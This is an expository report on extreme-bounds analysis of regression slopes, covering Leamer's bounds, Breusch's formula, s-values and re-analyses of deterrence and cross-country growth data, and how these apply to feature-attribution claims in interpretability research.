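# Extreme-bounds analysis of regression slopes as a check on interpretability claims about trained models

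## Why a slope depends on the other variables in the model

Extreme-bounds analysis is a method for checking regression results that comes from econometrics, the statistical side of economics. A regression estimates how strongly one variable goes with another, and the estimate can grow, shrink or change sign when the analyst adds or removes other variables. Most papers report one estimate or a handful, while extreme-bounds analysis reports the smallest and largest from a whole set of models. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, the economist Leamer (1983) described the problem as a habit of his own, and suggested that the choice might be arbitrary: "sometimes I control for variable z, sometimes I don't".

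Interpretability researchers, who study why trained machine-learning models give the outputs they give, have a habit that looks similar. A researcher trains one model, works out how much each input affected its output, and reports the result. Other models might have fitted the same data about as well while weighting the inputs differently. How far the econometric check applies to such a result depends on exactly what the researcher claims, which is easiest to see by looking at regression first.

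### Slopes, covariates and "held fixed"

Linear regression with one explanatory variable x models the outcome y as a straight line, y = a + b·x, plus an error for each case. Least squares picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The slope b is how much the predicted outcome changes when x increases by one unit. Adding a second variable s changes the equation to y = a + b·x + c·s, with a slope for each variable.

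The analyst usually cares about one of these slopes. The variable it belongs to is the focus variable, and any other variable the model could include or omit is a covariate. R-squared measures how well the model fits, as the share of the variation in y that its predictions account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

People usually read the slope for one variable in a model with several as the effect of that variable "with the others held fixed". OnlineStatBook's *Introduction to Multiple Regression* illustrates this with a model that predicts university grades from high-school grades and scores on the SAT, the US college admission test. The slope for high-school grades is 0.541. Regressing university grades only on the part of high-school grades that the SAT score does not predict gives the same slope. This part, called the residual, is a student's actual high-school average minus the average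 predicted from the SAT score alone. The fitted line for that prediction is −1.314 + 0.0036 × SAT, which gives about 3.0 for a student with a score of 1,200.

The slope on x uses only the part of x that the other variables cannot account for. *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted* (2016) objects to the words "held constant" for this reason. The objection is fair, since nobody held any student's SAT score constant, but the phrase is tolerable as shorthand for subtracting the part of x that the other variables predict. The slope depends on which other variables are in the model because a different set leaves a different residual.

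Each covariate is either in or out of a model, so p covariates give 2^p possible models. *Branch and Bound to Assess Stability of Regression Coefficients in Uncertain Models* (Knaeble, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts as 1,024 models for 10 covariates and 1,073,741,824 for 30. The set of models over which an analyst lets the slope vary is called the model space, and a model that uses only some of the available covariates is called sparse. Capping the number of covariates per model makes the space much smaller. With 30 covariates and at most three in any model, 4,526 models remain.

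Including every available variable does not solve the problem. Leamer mentions a data bank with 2,000 macroeconomic series but fewer than thirty annual observations, too few to fit them all. Even with plenty of data, adjusting for more covariates does not always bring a slope closer to a causal effect, as Knaeble and colleagues point out. Nor can researchers choose the variables by R-squared, because it never falls when a variable is added, even an irrelevant one.

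### A slope that changes sign

Take three standardised variables, meaning that each has an average of zero and a standard deviation (its typical spread) of one. With standardised variables, the slope in a one-variable regression is simply the correlation. Suppose the correlations are:

- corr(x, y) = 0.3
- corr(x, s) = 0.6
- corr(s, y) = 0.7

Alone in the model, x has a slope of 0.3. For the model with both variables, Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, give a formula that needs only the three correlations:

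slope of x = (corr(x,y) − corr(s,y) × corr(x,s)) / (1 − corr(x,s)²) = (0.3 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ −0.19

The same formula with x and s swapped gives a slope of 0.81 for s. R-squared is the sum of the two slopes, each multiplied by its variable's correlation with y.

| Variables in the model | Slope of x | Slope of s | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.30 | – | 0.09 |
| s | – | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| x and s | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

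The sign of the slope on x depends on whether the model includes s, because x and s are correlated. Someone who is one standard deviation above average on x is, on average, 0.6 above average on s as well. In the two-variable model, that difference in s is associated with 0.81 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49 of extra y. But people with high x show only 0.30 of extra y, so the model gives x a slope of −0.19 to account for the shortfall. When s is left out, the slope on x also includes the 0.49 associated with s, which makes it positive.

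By Nickerson and Brown's condition, the slope of x becomes negative here only when corr(x, s) exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. At a correlation of 0.2, the slope would still be positive, at 0.17.

Leamer illustrates the same point with a farm. Crop yield depends on fertiliser and light, but the farmer records only fertiliser. If the better-lit plots also got more fertiliser, the fertiliser slope includes part of the effect of light. It equals the slope fertiliser would have with light in the model, plus the slope of light times the increase in light per unit of fertiliser. In the worked example, this is −0.19 + 0.81 × 0.6 = 0.30.

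A slope can change sign even when it is statistically significant in both models. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, simulated the birth weight, adult weight and blood pressure of 1,000 men. With birth weight alone in the model, each extra kilogram at birth was associated with blood pressure 1.86 mmHg higher. With adult weight added, it was associated with blood pressure 3.71 mmHg lower, and R-squared rose from 0.011 to 0.283. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. An analyst who fitted only one of the models would have seen nothing wrong in its standard error, because a standard error measures sampling uncertainty for a given list of variables.

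### From slopes to feature attributions

In machine learning the explanatory variables are called features, and a feature attribution is the amount of a model's output assigned to one feature. SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over subsets of the others. In the usual versions, the subsets determine which inputs the method treats as known. Unlike extreme-bounds analysis, these versions don't refit the model for each subset.

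For a linear model, one common version of SHAP reduces to the slope times the feature's distance from its average, so the attribution changes in proportion to the slope. In the worked example, a person one standard deviation above average on x has an attribution of +0.30 in the first model and −0.19 in the third.

This report examines claims such as "the model relies on x, and x pushes the output up" when the evidence is a single fitted model. Such a claim concerns both size and direction, and both can change from one model to another. It could also be about at least three different things: this model, all good models of the data, or the world. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that interpretability researchers should name the exact quantity a claim is about, because without a precise target even well-designed metrics may validate structure no better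 than a random baseline.

### This model

Sometimes only one particular model matters, as when a bank has turned down a loan application and the applicant wants to know what to change. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of default risk to data from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by two versions of SHAP. The first version scores a feature by changing it while leaving its correlates alone. The second spreads credit across correlated features, even ones the model never uses. They then reset each applicant's features to the average, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell far more under the first ranking, which reflects what the model itself computes.

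On this reading, an attribution can be wrong, for example because the method credits a feature that the model ignores, but its correctness doesn't depend on other models. If the bank's model has a slope of −0.19 for x, a rival model with a slope of +0.30 doesn't change the applicant's result. The extreme-bounds check therefore cannot refute a correct description of one fixed model.

### All good models of the data

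Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a type of regression that sets many slopes to exactly zero. A lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. A dropped gene's zero slope correctly describes the lasso, but it is not much use to a biologist looking for genes that affect the response, because the dropped gene may be one of them. In this case, the ranking that spread credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40.

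The biologist wants to know what the data support. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) observe that a variable can be important in one well-performing model and unimportant in another. They propose reporting the range of its importance across every model in a chosen class that predicts nearly as well as a benchmark. The check can refute the claim that good models of these data rely on x and that x pushes the output up, because the claim is false if x does nothing, or pushes the output down, in even one good model.

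But the range of slopes depends on which models count as good. In the table above, the model in which x has a positive slope explains 9% of the variation, while the model with both variables explains 51%. Anyone who had measured s would reject the first model. In the models that fit well, x either has a negative slope or is absent (s alone explains 49%). The slope of x therefore ranges from −0.19 to 0.30 across all subsets, but is never above zero in the good models. An analyst who had never measured s would have only the 9% model, and no way of knowing that adding s would make the slope negative.

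### The world

The most ambitious reading is that x actually raises the outcome. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no attribution can establish this by itself, however accurate the model and however exact the explanation. Accuracy is how well the model's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Since neither concerns how the outcome comes about, the missing premise has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly argues that mechanisms found inside models are a source of hypotheses about the outside domain, to be tested with independent evidence.

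*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast raise blood glucose, but the breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. When diabetes is predicted from carbohydrates and blood glucose, SHAP-style attributions give carbohydrates a negative score. This makes sense for prediction, because a large breakfast helps explain a high glucose reading and so makes diabetes a less likely explanation. Interpreted as a causal effect, the score would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

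Checking whether accurate models agree would not reveal this error. For data that follow Martin and Haufe's equations, a linear regression on both measurements has an R-squared of about 0.67 and a carbohydrate slope of about −0.007 per gram. Every model that uses both measurements well will also give carbohydrates a negative slope. The regression on carbohydrates alone has the causally correct slope of zero, but its R-squared is also zero, so an analyst who keeps only the accurate models discards it.

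An analyst can still use a range of slopes to learn about causes by adding assumptions. A set of covariates is admissible if adjusting for exactly that set makes the slope equal to the causal effect. Knaeble and colleagues assume that at least one admissible set exists among the measured covariates. This is a weaker assumption than knowing which set is admissible, and it is enough to place the causal effect between the smallest and largest slopes. In the breakfast example, the admissible set is the empty one, and the causal effect is at one end of the range from −0.007 to 0.

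The data cannot show which causal assumption is right. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, demonstrates this for Tu and colleagues' birth-weight variables. If heavier babies become heavier adults and adult weight raises blood pressure, the model without adult weight gives the total effect of birth weight. If instead an unmeasured cause, perhaps genetic, affects both weights, the model with adult weight is the right one. Both explanations fit the same correlations, but they call for slopes of opposite sign.

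The models worth searching are the accurate ones if the claim is about what the data support, and the causally defensible ones if the claim is about the world. As a check, anyone who reports a slope or an attribution from one model should also report its range across the models that a reasonable analyst could have fitted.

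## What can be proved about the range of a slope

The obvious way to find the range of a slope is to fit a regression for every subset of the covariates and note the smallest and largest result. Leamer wanted to consider more models than these. Economists often print a table showing how a slope changes as they add or drop a few variables. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer objected that such tables cover only an infinitesimal part of the possible assumptions. He argued that researchers should instead report which whole sets of assumptions lead to the same conclusion and which do not, an idea he summarized as "The mapping is the message." In linear regression, a short formula gives the exact extremes of a slope over infinitely many models.

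### Free and doubtful variables

The analyst first sorts the explanatory variables into free and doubtful ones. Free variables stay in every model. Before seeing the data, the analyst believes that the slopes of the doubtful variables are zero, so a model may leave these variables out. The focus variable is usually free.

If s1 and s2 are doubtful variables, a model can include both, either or neither, or it can combine them into a single new variable such as s1 + 2·s2. Leamer (2018), in *Extreme Bounds Analysis*, describes the method as finding how extreme the estimates can be under any linear homogeneous restrictions on the chosen slopes. Using s1 + 2·s2 imposes one such restriction, that the slope of s2 is twice the slope of s1. Dropping s2 imposes another, that its slope is zero. The extreme bounds are the smallest and largest slopes of the focus variable across all such restrictions.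 The slope is robust in Leamer's sense if the bounds exclude zero, and fragile if they include it.

Subsets alone are not enough because analysts can code the same information in different ways. In *The Fragility of Sensitivity Analysis*, Ericsson considers an analyst who replaces s1 and s2 with s1 − s2 and s2. For example, a study of the demand for money might include two interest rates, or one rate and the gap between the two. With both variables in the model, the coding does not affect the predictions or the slope of x. But dropping s2 leaves s1 under one coding and s1 − s2 under the other, and these can give x different slopes.

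In an example with standardised variables, the focus variable x has a correlation of 0.6 with s1 and 0 with s2, and s1 and s2 are uncorrelated. The outcome y has correlations of 0.2 with x, 0.3 with s1 and −0.6 with s2.

| In the model besides x | Slope of x | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| s1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| s2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| s1 and s2 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| s1 − s2 | −0.09 | 0.41 |
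| s1 − 0.55·s2 | −0.12 | 0.32 |
| s1 + 1.15·s2 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The first four rows are the subsets under the original coding. The slope of x is positive in all of them, so an analyst using that coding would call it robust. An analyst who had coded the same data as s1 − s2 and s2 would have fitted the fifth model instead of the second, reported a range from −0.09 to 0.20, and called the slope fragile.

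Leamer and Leonard solved this problem in 1983 by taking the extremes over every linear combination of the doubtful variables. Recoding cannot change that set. The last two rows show the combinations that produce the extremes here, −0.12 and 0.36.

### The formula for the bounds

Nobody has to search through the combinations. Breusch showed in 1990 that the bounds follow from the output of just two regressions: a full one with all the doubtful variables and a short one with none. In the form that Ericsson reports, with the symbols renamed, the formula is:

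bounds = (b_full + b_short)/2 ± ½ · √( [se_full² − (σ²_full/σ²_short) · se_short²] · q · F )

- b_full and b_short are the slopes of the focus variable in the two regressions.
- se_full and se_short are the standard errors of those slopes.
- σ²_full and σ²_short are the estimated variances of the errors, meaning the part of y that each regression leaves unexplained.
- q is the number of doubtful variables.
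- F is the F-statistic for dropping all the doubtful variables at once. Multiplied by q, it is the resulting increase in the sum of squared errors, divided by σ²_full.

The interval is centred halfway between the full and short slopes, and its width depends on the product of two quantities. The first, q · F, measures the loss of fit from dropping the doubtful variables. The second, the term in square brackets, measures how much precision the slope loses when those variables are included. The ratio of variances makes the two standard errors comparable, since the short regression usually has larger residuals.

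If either quantity is close to zero, the bounds are narrow. When dropping the doubtful variables barely reduces the fit, they explain little of y beyond what the free variables explain, so dropping them barely changes the slope of x. When precision barely changes, the doubtful variables predict almost none of the variation in x, so the residual of x and the slope of x are nearly the same whichever of them the model includes.

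With standardised data and x as the only free variable, the formula simplifies. Write R²_x for the share of the variation in x that the doubtful variables predict. The half-width of the interval is then:

½ · √( R²_x/(1 − R²_x) · (R²_full − R²_short) )

In the example, R²_x is 0.36 and R-squared rises from 0.04 to 0.45, which gives a half-width of 0.24. The midpoint of 0.03 and 0.20 is about 0.12, so the bounds are −0.12 and 0.36, as in the table.

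This version of the formula does not include the sample size. As data accumulate, extreme bounds settle at a fixed width instead of continuing to shrink as a confidence interval does. Leamer likewise noted in 1983 that a larger sample reduces sampling uncertainty but not uncertainty about the specification.

### When a slope cannot change sign

An analyst can sometimes rule out a change of sign without fitting a second regression. Leamer (1975) proved in *A result on the sign of restricted least-squares estimates* that dropping a variable cannot change the sign of a retained slope whose t-value (the slope divided by its standard error) is larger in absolute value than that of the dropped variable. Both t-values come from the regression that includes both variables.

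The proof is short. Suppose the analyst drops s from a regression that also contains x. Least squares then gives

(new slope of x) / (old standard error of x) = t_x − c · t_s

where c is the correlation between the estimated slopes of x and s. Since c lies between −1 and 1, c · t_s is never larger in absolute size than t_s. If t_x is larger than t_s in absolute size, subtracting c · t_s cannot push the result past zero.

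In the earlier three-correlation example, x had a slope of −0.19 with s in the model and 0.30 without it. With 100 observations, the t-values are −2.1 for x and 9.2 for s, and c is −0.6. The right-hand side is therefore −2.1 + 0.6 × 9.2 ≈ 3.4, and multiplying by the old standard error of 0.089 gives the new slope of 0.30. The slope of x was statistically significant by the usual standard of an absolute t-value above 2, but dropping s, which had a t-value of 9.2, still reversed the slope's sign.

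The theorem uses t-values but makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Giles (1989), in *Coefficient Sign Changes When Restricting Regression Models Under Instrumental Variables Estimation*, stresses that the result is algebraic and uses this to extend it to instrumental variables, a method for cases where an explanatory variable is correlated with the error. The theorem also covers SHAP attributions from a linear model when they are proportional to the slope. It does not cover decision trees or neural networks, because the proof relies on the algebra of least squares.

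A larger t-value on the dropped variable makes a change of sign possible, but not certain. For two standardised variables, Leamer (2015), in *S-values*, gives the exact condition. The slope of x has the same sign with and without s if and only if

corr(s, y)/corr(x, y) × corr(x, s) < 1

In the three-correlation example, the left side is 0.7/0.3 × 0.6 = 1.4, so the slope of x changes sign. Swapping x and s gives 0.26, so the slope of s keeps its sign. The two slopes can't both change sign, because the product of the two left sides is corr(x, s)², which is less than 1. If x and s are equally correlated with y, neither slope can change sign.

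The 1975 theorem covers dropping one variable, and it can mislead an analyst who drops several. Suppose the three-correlation example had two near-identical measurements of s, with a correlation of 0.98 between them and the same correlations with x and y as before. In a sample of 100, x has a t-value of −2.2 and each measurement has one of only 1.2, because the two carry nearly the same information. Dropping one measurement keeps the slope of x negative, as the theorem guarantees, at −0.19, but dropping both changes it to 0.30.

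The same example refutes a conjecture in Leamer's 2015 slides. Leamer suggested that the full regression and the regressions that drop a single variable would show every sign that a slope takes across all subsets. In the example, the slope of x is negative in the full regression and when only one of the two measurements of s is dropped, but positive when both are dropped.

A stricter test covers groups of variables. If t_x² is larger than q · F, no linear combination of the doubtful variables can change the sign of the slope on x. With one doubtful variable, F is t_s², and the test reduces to the 1975 theorem. Giles credits McAleer, Pagan and Visco with extending the theorem to arbitrary linear combinations in 1986. With the two measurements of s, t_x² is about 5 and q · F is about 86, so the test does not rule out a sign change.

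All of these results concern measured variables. For unmeasured variables, researchers often report Oster's delta, a measure of how important the omitted variables would have to be to overturn a result. Masten and Poirier, in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, show that omitted variables can reverse a slope's sign much more easily than they can make the slope exactly zero. A large delta can therefore look reassuring even when a much smaller one could change the sign. They propose a modified measure.

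### A t-value for the choice of model

Leamer's s-value (the s stands for "sturdy") puts the range of a slope into a single number. A t-value compares an estimate with its sampling error. An s-value compares the centre of the range with half its length:

s-value = (centre of the range) / (half the length of the range)

An s-value above 1 or below −1 means the range excludes zero. In the three-correlation example, the slope of x runs from −0.19 to 0.30, so the centre is 0.056, half the length is 0.244 and the s-value is 0.23. The slope of s runs from 0.70 to 0.81, and its s-value is 13.4.

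The sign of x's slope therefore passes the usual test for sampling error but fails the test for the choice of model. If the sample grew to 10,000 observations with the same correlations, the t-value of x would be about −21, but its s-value would still be 0.23.

With many variables, a range over all linear combinations can be too wide to be useful. The general version, in *S-values* (2016), therefore uses prior distributions, which describe what an analyst believes about the slopes before seeing the data. Dropping a variable means being certain that its slope is zero, and leaving it free means having no opinion about the slope. The general version centres all the priors on zero but lets their strength vary within limits set by how much of the variation in y the analyst expects the variables to explain. The paper uses three ranges for this expected R-squared. The R package *sValues* (Cinelli,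 2025) does the calculations.

### Extremes from models that fit badly

The models that produce the extreme bounds may fit the data poorly. In the table above, the slope of −0.12 comes from a model with an R-squared of 0.32 and the slope of 0.36 from one with 0.17, while the full model has 0.45. There seems to be little reason to doubt a slope because a model that explains 17% of the variation gives a different one.

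*Reasonable Extreme Bounds Analysis* (Granger and Uhlig, 1988) proposes keeping only models whose R-squared is high enough relative to the full model's. In the three-correlation example, any minimum above about 18% of the full model's R-squared excludes the positive slope and leaves only −0.19.

The floor is less useful in the example with s1 and s2. If the analyst requires 90% of the maximum R-squared, the slope of x can still be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.19. The range excludes zero only when the floor exceeds 99.5%, because the slope in the full model is just 0.03 and models that fit almost as well give slopes on both sides of zero. So a fit restriction can settle the sign if the models that give the opposite sign fit badly, but not if they fit well. The analyst also has to choose the floor, since the algebra does not determine it. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's range of importance requires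 a similar choice of tolerance.

Leamer and Leonard had suggested a different restriction, keeping only estimates inside a 95% likelihood ellipsoid, which is roughly the set of slopes that the data do not reject in favour of the full model's estimates. As the sample grows, this set shrinks towards the full regression's slopes, unlike the set allowed by a fixed R-squared floor. With enough data, the analyst is in effect trusting the full regression. That may be reasonable when the claim is about what the data support, but it's riskier for a causal claim, since the better-fitting regression in the breakfast example had the wrong causal slope.

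### Sampling error in the bounds themselves

Extreme bounds are estimated from a sample, so another sample would give different bounds. McAleer and Veall (1989), in *How Fragile Are Fragile Inferences?*, measured this variation with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the bounds. Using the state-level data on capital punishment that Leamer had analysed, they found that some bounds had standard errors large enough to warrant caution.

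Magee (1990), in *The Asymptotic Variance of Extreme Bounds*, showed how to approximate the variance of the bounds from standard regression output, without resampling. For the three-correlation example with 100 observations, the approximation gives standard errors of about 0.09 for the lower bound and 0.07 for the upper one. Levine and Renelt, who used extreme bounds to study economic growth, also included sampling error in the range. According to Ericsson, their version extends each bound outwards by roughly two standard errors. In this example, that would widen the interval from [−0.19, 0.30] to [−0.36, 0.44].

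Allowing for sampling error can only widen the interval, so it can make a robust slope fragile but can't make a fragile slope robust. A fit restriction has the opposite effect, because it can only narrow the interval. An analyst who calls a slope robust or fragile should therefore state which of these adjustments they made.

### Is this only an F-test?

McAleer and Pagan (1985) attacked the method most directly, in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*. They showed that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic for deleting variables, and concluded that the method is no improvement on traditional ones. They also argued that it is arbitrary in exactly the same way as the selective reporting it was supposed to replace. In the journal version, *What will take the con out of econometrics?* (1985), they and Volker describe the bounds as the product of "highly arbitrary restrictions"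 on a model's parameters.

Breusch's formula computes the bounds from ordinary regression output, so they contain no information beyond it. But the F-statistic alone doesn't determine them. F measures whether the doubtful variables help to explain y, while the bounds measure how far the slope of x moves when the analyst drops or combines those variables. If x is uncorrelated with the doubtful variables, F can be very large even though the bounds coincide.

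The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. The model that gives a slope of −0.12 in the table fixes the slopes of s1 and s2 in a ratio of 1 to −0.55, which no theory would suggest. Leamer and Leonard include such models, which nobody would propose, so that recoding the variables doesn't change the bounds. The result also depends on which variables the analyst treats as free and which as doubtful. In the three-correlation example, the slope of x is fragile if s is doubtful, but if s is free, there is only one model, and its slope is −0.19. Ericsson lists a related objection from McAleer and co-authors, that the result depends on the value the analyst expects the doubtful slopes to have. Shrinking a slope towards zero makes little sense if the analyst has good reason to think it is 0.8.

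As an alternative, McAleer, Pagan and Volker recommended choosing a general model, simplifying it, and then rigorously testing the preferred version. Ericsson similarly argues that wide bounds need not be a worry. If a test rejects dropping a variable, the change in slope is the bias from leaving out something that belongs in the model.

Leamer replied in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. He described the three-stage procedure as one improvised way of choosing among many possible models, and questioned setting many slopes to zero because they fall short of an arbitrary significance level. He added that economists already test fragility whenever a result matters, but haphazardly, by publishing rival regressions. Leamer wanted them to do it systematically, and to trust a conclusion only if the set of models is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range is narrow enough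 to be useful.

This reply does not show that any particular division into free and doubtful variables is correct. Leamer's 1983 paper had dealt with that problem by calculating separate bounds for five imaginary researchers, each with a different list of doubtful variables. Readers can use the bounds for the list closest to their own views. In the three-correlation example, only a reader who thinks s belongs in every model can disregard the slope of 0.30.

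## What re-analyses of published data found

Leamer's test case was whether executions deter murder. The data in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* cover 44 US states in 1950, 35 of which carried out executions. With every explanatory variable in the model, each additional execution is associated with 13.22 fewer murders. The standard error is 7.2, so the t-value is about −1.8, slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance even before considering other choices of variables.

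The focus variable is the number of executions per murder conviction. The other variables fall into three groups:

- **Punishment:** the probability of conviction and the median time that murderers served in prison.
- **Economic:** median income, the share of families on less than half of it, unemployment and labour-force participation.
- **Social:** the shares of the population that are nonwhite, young, urban and male, the share of husband-and-wife families, and whether the state is in the South.

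Another yes/no variable marks the states that executed anyone, and Leamer treated it both as free and as doubtful. The five imaginary researchers disagree about the other variables.

| Imaginary researcher | Doubtful variables | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational maximizer | social | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Right winger | economic, social | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Eye for an eye | time served, economic, social | −28.66 | 1.91 |
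| Crime of passion | executions, conviction, time served | −17.32 | 4.10 |
| Bleeding heart | executions, conviction, time served, social | −25.59 | 12.37 |

In the first three rows, each list of doubtful variables contains the one above it, so the bounds cannot narrow from one row to the next. The right winger and the eye-for-an-eye researcher differ over one variable, the time murderers served. Moving it from free to doubtful raises the upper bound from −0.86 to 1.91, which makes the deterrent effect fragile.

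The last two rows need more care because they treat the focus variable itself as doubtful. A model that drops this variable gives executions an effect of zero, so the range must include zero whatever the data are, and only how far it extends past zero is informative. For the bleeding heart, the range reaches 12.37 extra murders per execution, which Leamer suggests could reflect a brutalizing effect on society. But that extreme may come from one of the arbitrary combinations of variables that McAleer, Pagan and Volker objected to.

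Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to be believed. The table supports a slightly weaker conclusion. Two of the five researchers get a negative effect throughout, two could not have got a robust result of either sign, and the fifth narrowly misses a robust result. Leamer also notes that states with many murders may have adopted the death penalty in response, a problem that no choice among these covariates would fix.

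### Growth across countries

Growth economists had a larger version of the same problem. Brock and Durlauf point out in *Growth Empirics and Reality* (2001) that theories of growth do not exclude one another, so, for example, inequality can affect growth whether or not trade policy does. Researchers had proposed more than 90 explanatory variables but had data for about 120 countries at best.

Levine and Renelt (1992), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, introduced extreme-bounds analysis to the literature on economic growth. Every regression included the variable under test, investment as a share of GDP, initial GDP per head, initial secondary-school enrolment and population growth. They ran regressions with every combination of up to three more variables from a pool of policy and political indicators. The lower bound was the smallest value of the tested variable's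 slope minus two standard errors, and the upper bound was the largest value of the slope plus two standard errors.

Using extreme-bounds analysis, Levine and Renelt found a robust positive correlation between investment and growth, and another between trade and investment. According to Minier (2007), in *Nonlinearities and Robustness in Growth Regressions*, initial income and secondary enrolment also passed the test, but the more than 30 other variables all failed.

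This test differs from Leamer's in two ways. It drops variables but does not combine them, so recoding the data can change the result. It also counts sampling error, so one regression with an insignificant slope is enough to classify a variable as fragile, even if the slope never changes sign.

When extreme bounds include sampling error, a variable that is a real cause can be classified as fragile. Brock and Durlauf consider a variable d that causes growth and is itself caused by c. Suppose that d and c have a correlation of 0.95, that all variables are standardised, and that the true slope of d is 0.3. With 100 countries and d alone in the model, the t-value is about 3.1. Adding c leaves the expected slope at 0.3 but raises its standard error from about 0.10 to 0.31, so the lower bound falls to −0.32 and d counts as fragile. Under Leamer's original bounds, which leave out sampling error,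 d would not have counted as fragile.

If trade raises growth by encouraging investment, a regression that controls for investment will show little effect of trade. Trade could therefore be important even if its slope in that regression is fragile, and the robust link between trade and investment gives some reason to suspect that it is.

### Four million regressions

In *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, Sala-i-Martin (1997) suspected that the extreme-bounds test was too hard for any variable to pass. If the estimates of a slope fall on both sides of zero, anyone who runs enough regressions will eventually find one with the wrong sign.

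The study tested 59 variables. Each regression contained income, life expectancy and primary-school enrolment in 1960, the variable under test, and three of the other 58. That gives 30,856 regressions per variable, or about 1.8 million in total. Sala-i-Martin then repeated the regressions with investment included in every model. Larger models were impractical in 1997, because allowing six variables from the pool without any fixed ones would have meant 3.9 billion regressions, or about four years of computing on Sala-i-Martin's computer.

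Of the 59 variables, 58 failed the extreme test. The exception was the Confucian share of the population, which is zero for most countries and in effect picks out the fast-growing economies of East Asia. The variables that failed otherwise differed widely, as a few rows from the January 1997 working paper show. The last column is the share of the slope's distribution on one side of zero, with better-fitting models given more weight.

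| Variable | Lower bound | Upper bound | Regressions where significant | Weighted share on one side of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction Confucian | 0.0038 | 0.1266 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Equipment investment | −0.0396 | 0.5268 | 99.97% | 1.000 |
| Financial depth (liquid liabilities/GDP) | −0.0335 | 0.0802 | 69.32% | 0.735 |
| Revolutions and coups | −0.0377 | 0.0358 | 2.81% | 0.995 |
| Land area | −0.0031 | 0.0043 | 0.02% | 0.532 |

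Equipment investment and land area both count as fragile under the extreme test, even though equipment investment was insignificant in only about nine of its 30,856 regressions, while land area was insignificant in nearly all of them.

The variables that had passed Levine and Renelt's test failed in the re-analysis. Initial income was significant in all but seven of 32,509 regressions, and investment in 97%, but the bounds for both included zero. Secondary enrolment was significant in only 2.5%, in models that already contained primary enrolment and life expectancy. Whether a variable counts as robust therefore depends heavily on which other variables the analyst always includes and which are in the pool from which the rest are drawn.

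Sala-i-Martin proposed replacing the two labels with a degree of confidence. Each regression's estimated slope and standard error imply a probability that the true slope is above zero. The method averages these probabilities, weighting each regression by its likelihood, a measure of how well it fits the data. A variable passes if at least 95% of the weighted distribution is on one side of zero. By this standard, 21 of the 59 variables passed, or 22 assuming the slopes follow a normal distribution across models. Those that passed included openness to trade, the rule of law and several regional and religious variables. Government spending, inflation and most measures of financial development did not pass.

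The weighting affects some scores a good deal. Revolutions and coups scored 0.995 although the slope was significant in under 3% of regressions, because a few well-fitting models received nearly all the weight. In a plain average, the score drops to 0.696. Sala-i-Martin's text lists four variables that fall below 0.95 without weights, but the accompanying table shows two more, political rights and the degree of capitalism. Financial depth rises from 0.735 with weights to 0.962 without them.

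A model may also fit well for the wrong reason if growth itself affects one of its explanatory variables. Sala-i-Martin reports the unweighted results because of this problem. Revolutions and wars also stopped passing the test once every model included investment, which suggests that any association they have with growth operates through investment.

### Should one poor model have a veto?

Under the extreme test, any single regression "carries a veto", as Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004) put it in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, so even one that fits badly can make a variable fail. A minimum on fit, like Granger and Uhlig's, excludes the worst models, but any single model above the minimum can still make the variable fail.

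Whether one good model should be enough to reject a claim about a slope depends on the claim. A single good model with the opposite sign refutes the claim that the slope has the same sign in all good models, but it isn't enough to reject the claim that the slope is probably positive.

Brock and Durlauf treat this as a question about decisions. Suppose a government is considering a policy whose effect on growth is the slope of x. It could act whenever the average slope across models, weighted by their probabilities, is positive. Or it could act only if the slope is positive in every model, which is the extreme-bounds rule, and makes sense for a government that cares only about the worst case. They also describe a compromise, which is to act if

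(1 − ε) × (average slope) + ε × (lowest slope) > 0

where ε runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much weight the government gives to the worst case.

For equipment investment, the weighted average slope is 0.217. With the lower bound of −0.040 as the worst case, the rule favours action unless ε exceeds about 0.85. This assumes that the slope is causal, which none of these regressions establishes, but it shows how cautious a decision-maker must be before those nine or so regressions outweigh the rest.

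### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging develops the weighting idea further. The analyst gives each model a prior probability, updates it using the data, and averages the slopes using the updated probabilities as weights. In the version that Sala-i-Martin and colleagues use, with T observations and k explanatory variables,

weight of a model ∝ prior probability × T^(−k/2) × SSE^(−T/2)

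where SSE is the model's sum of squared errors. The last factor rewards fit and the middle one penalizes extra variables. Without the penalty, larger models would always gain.

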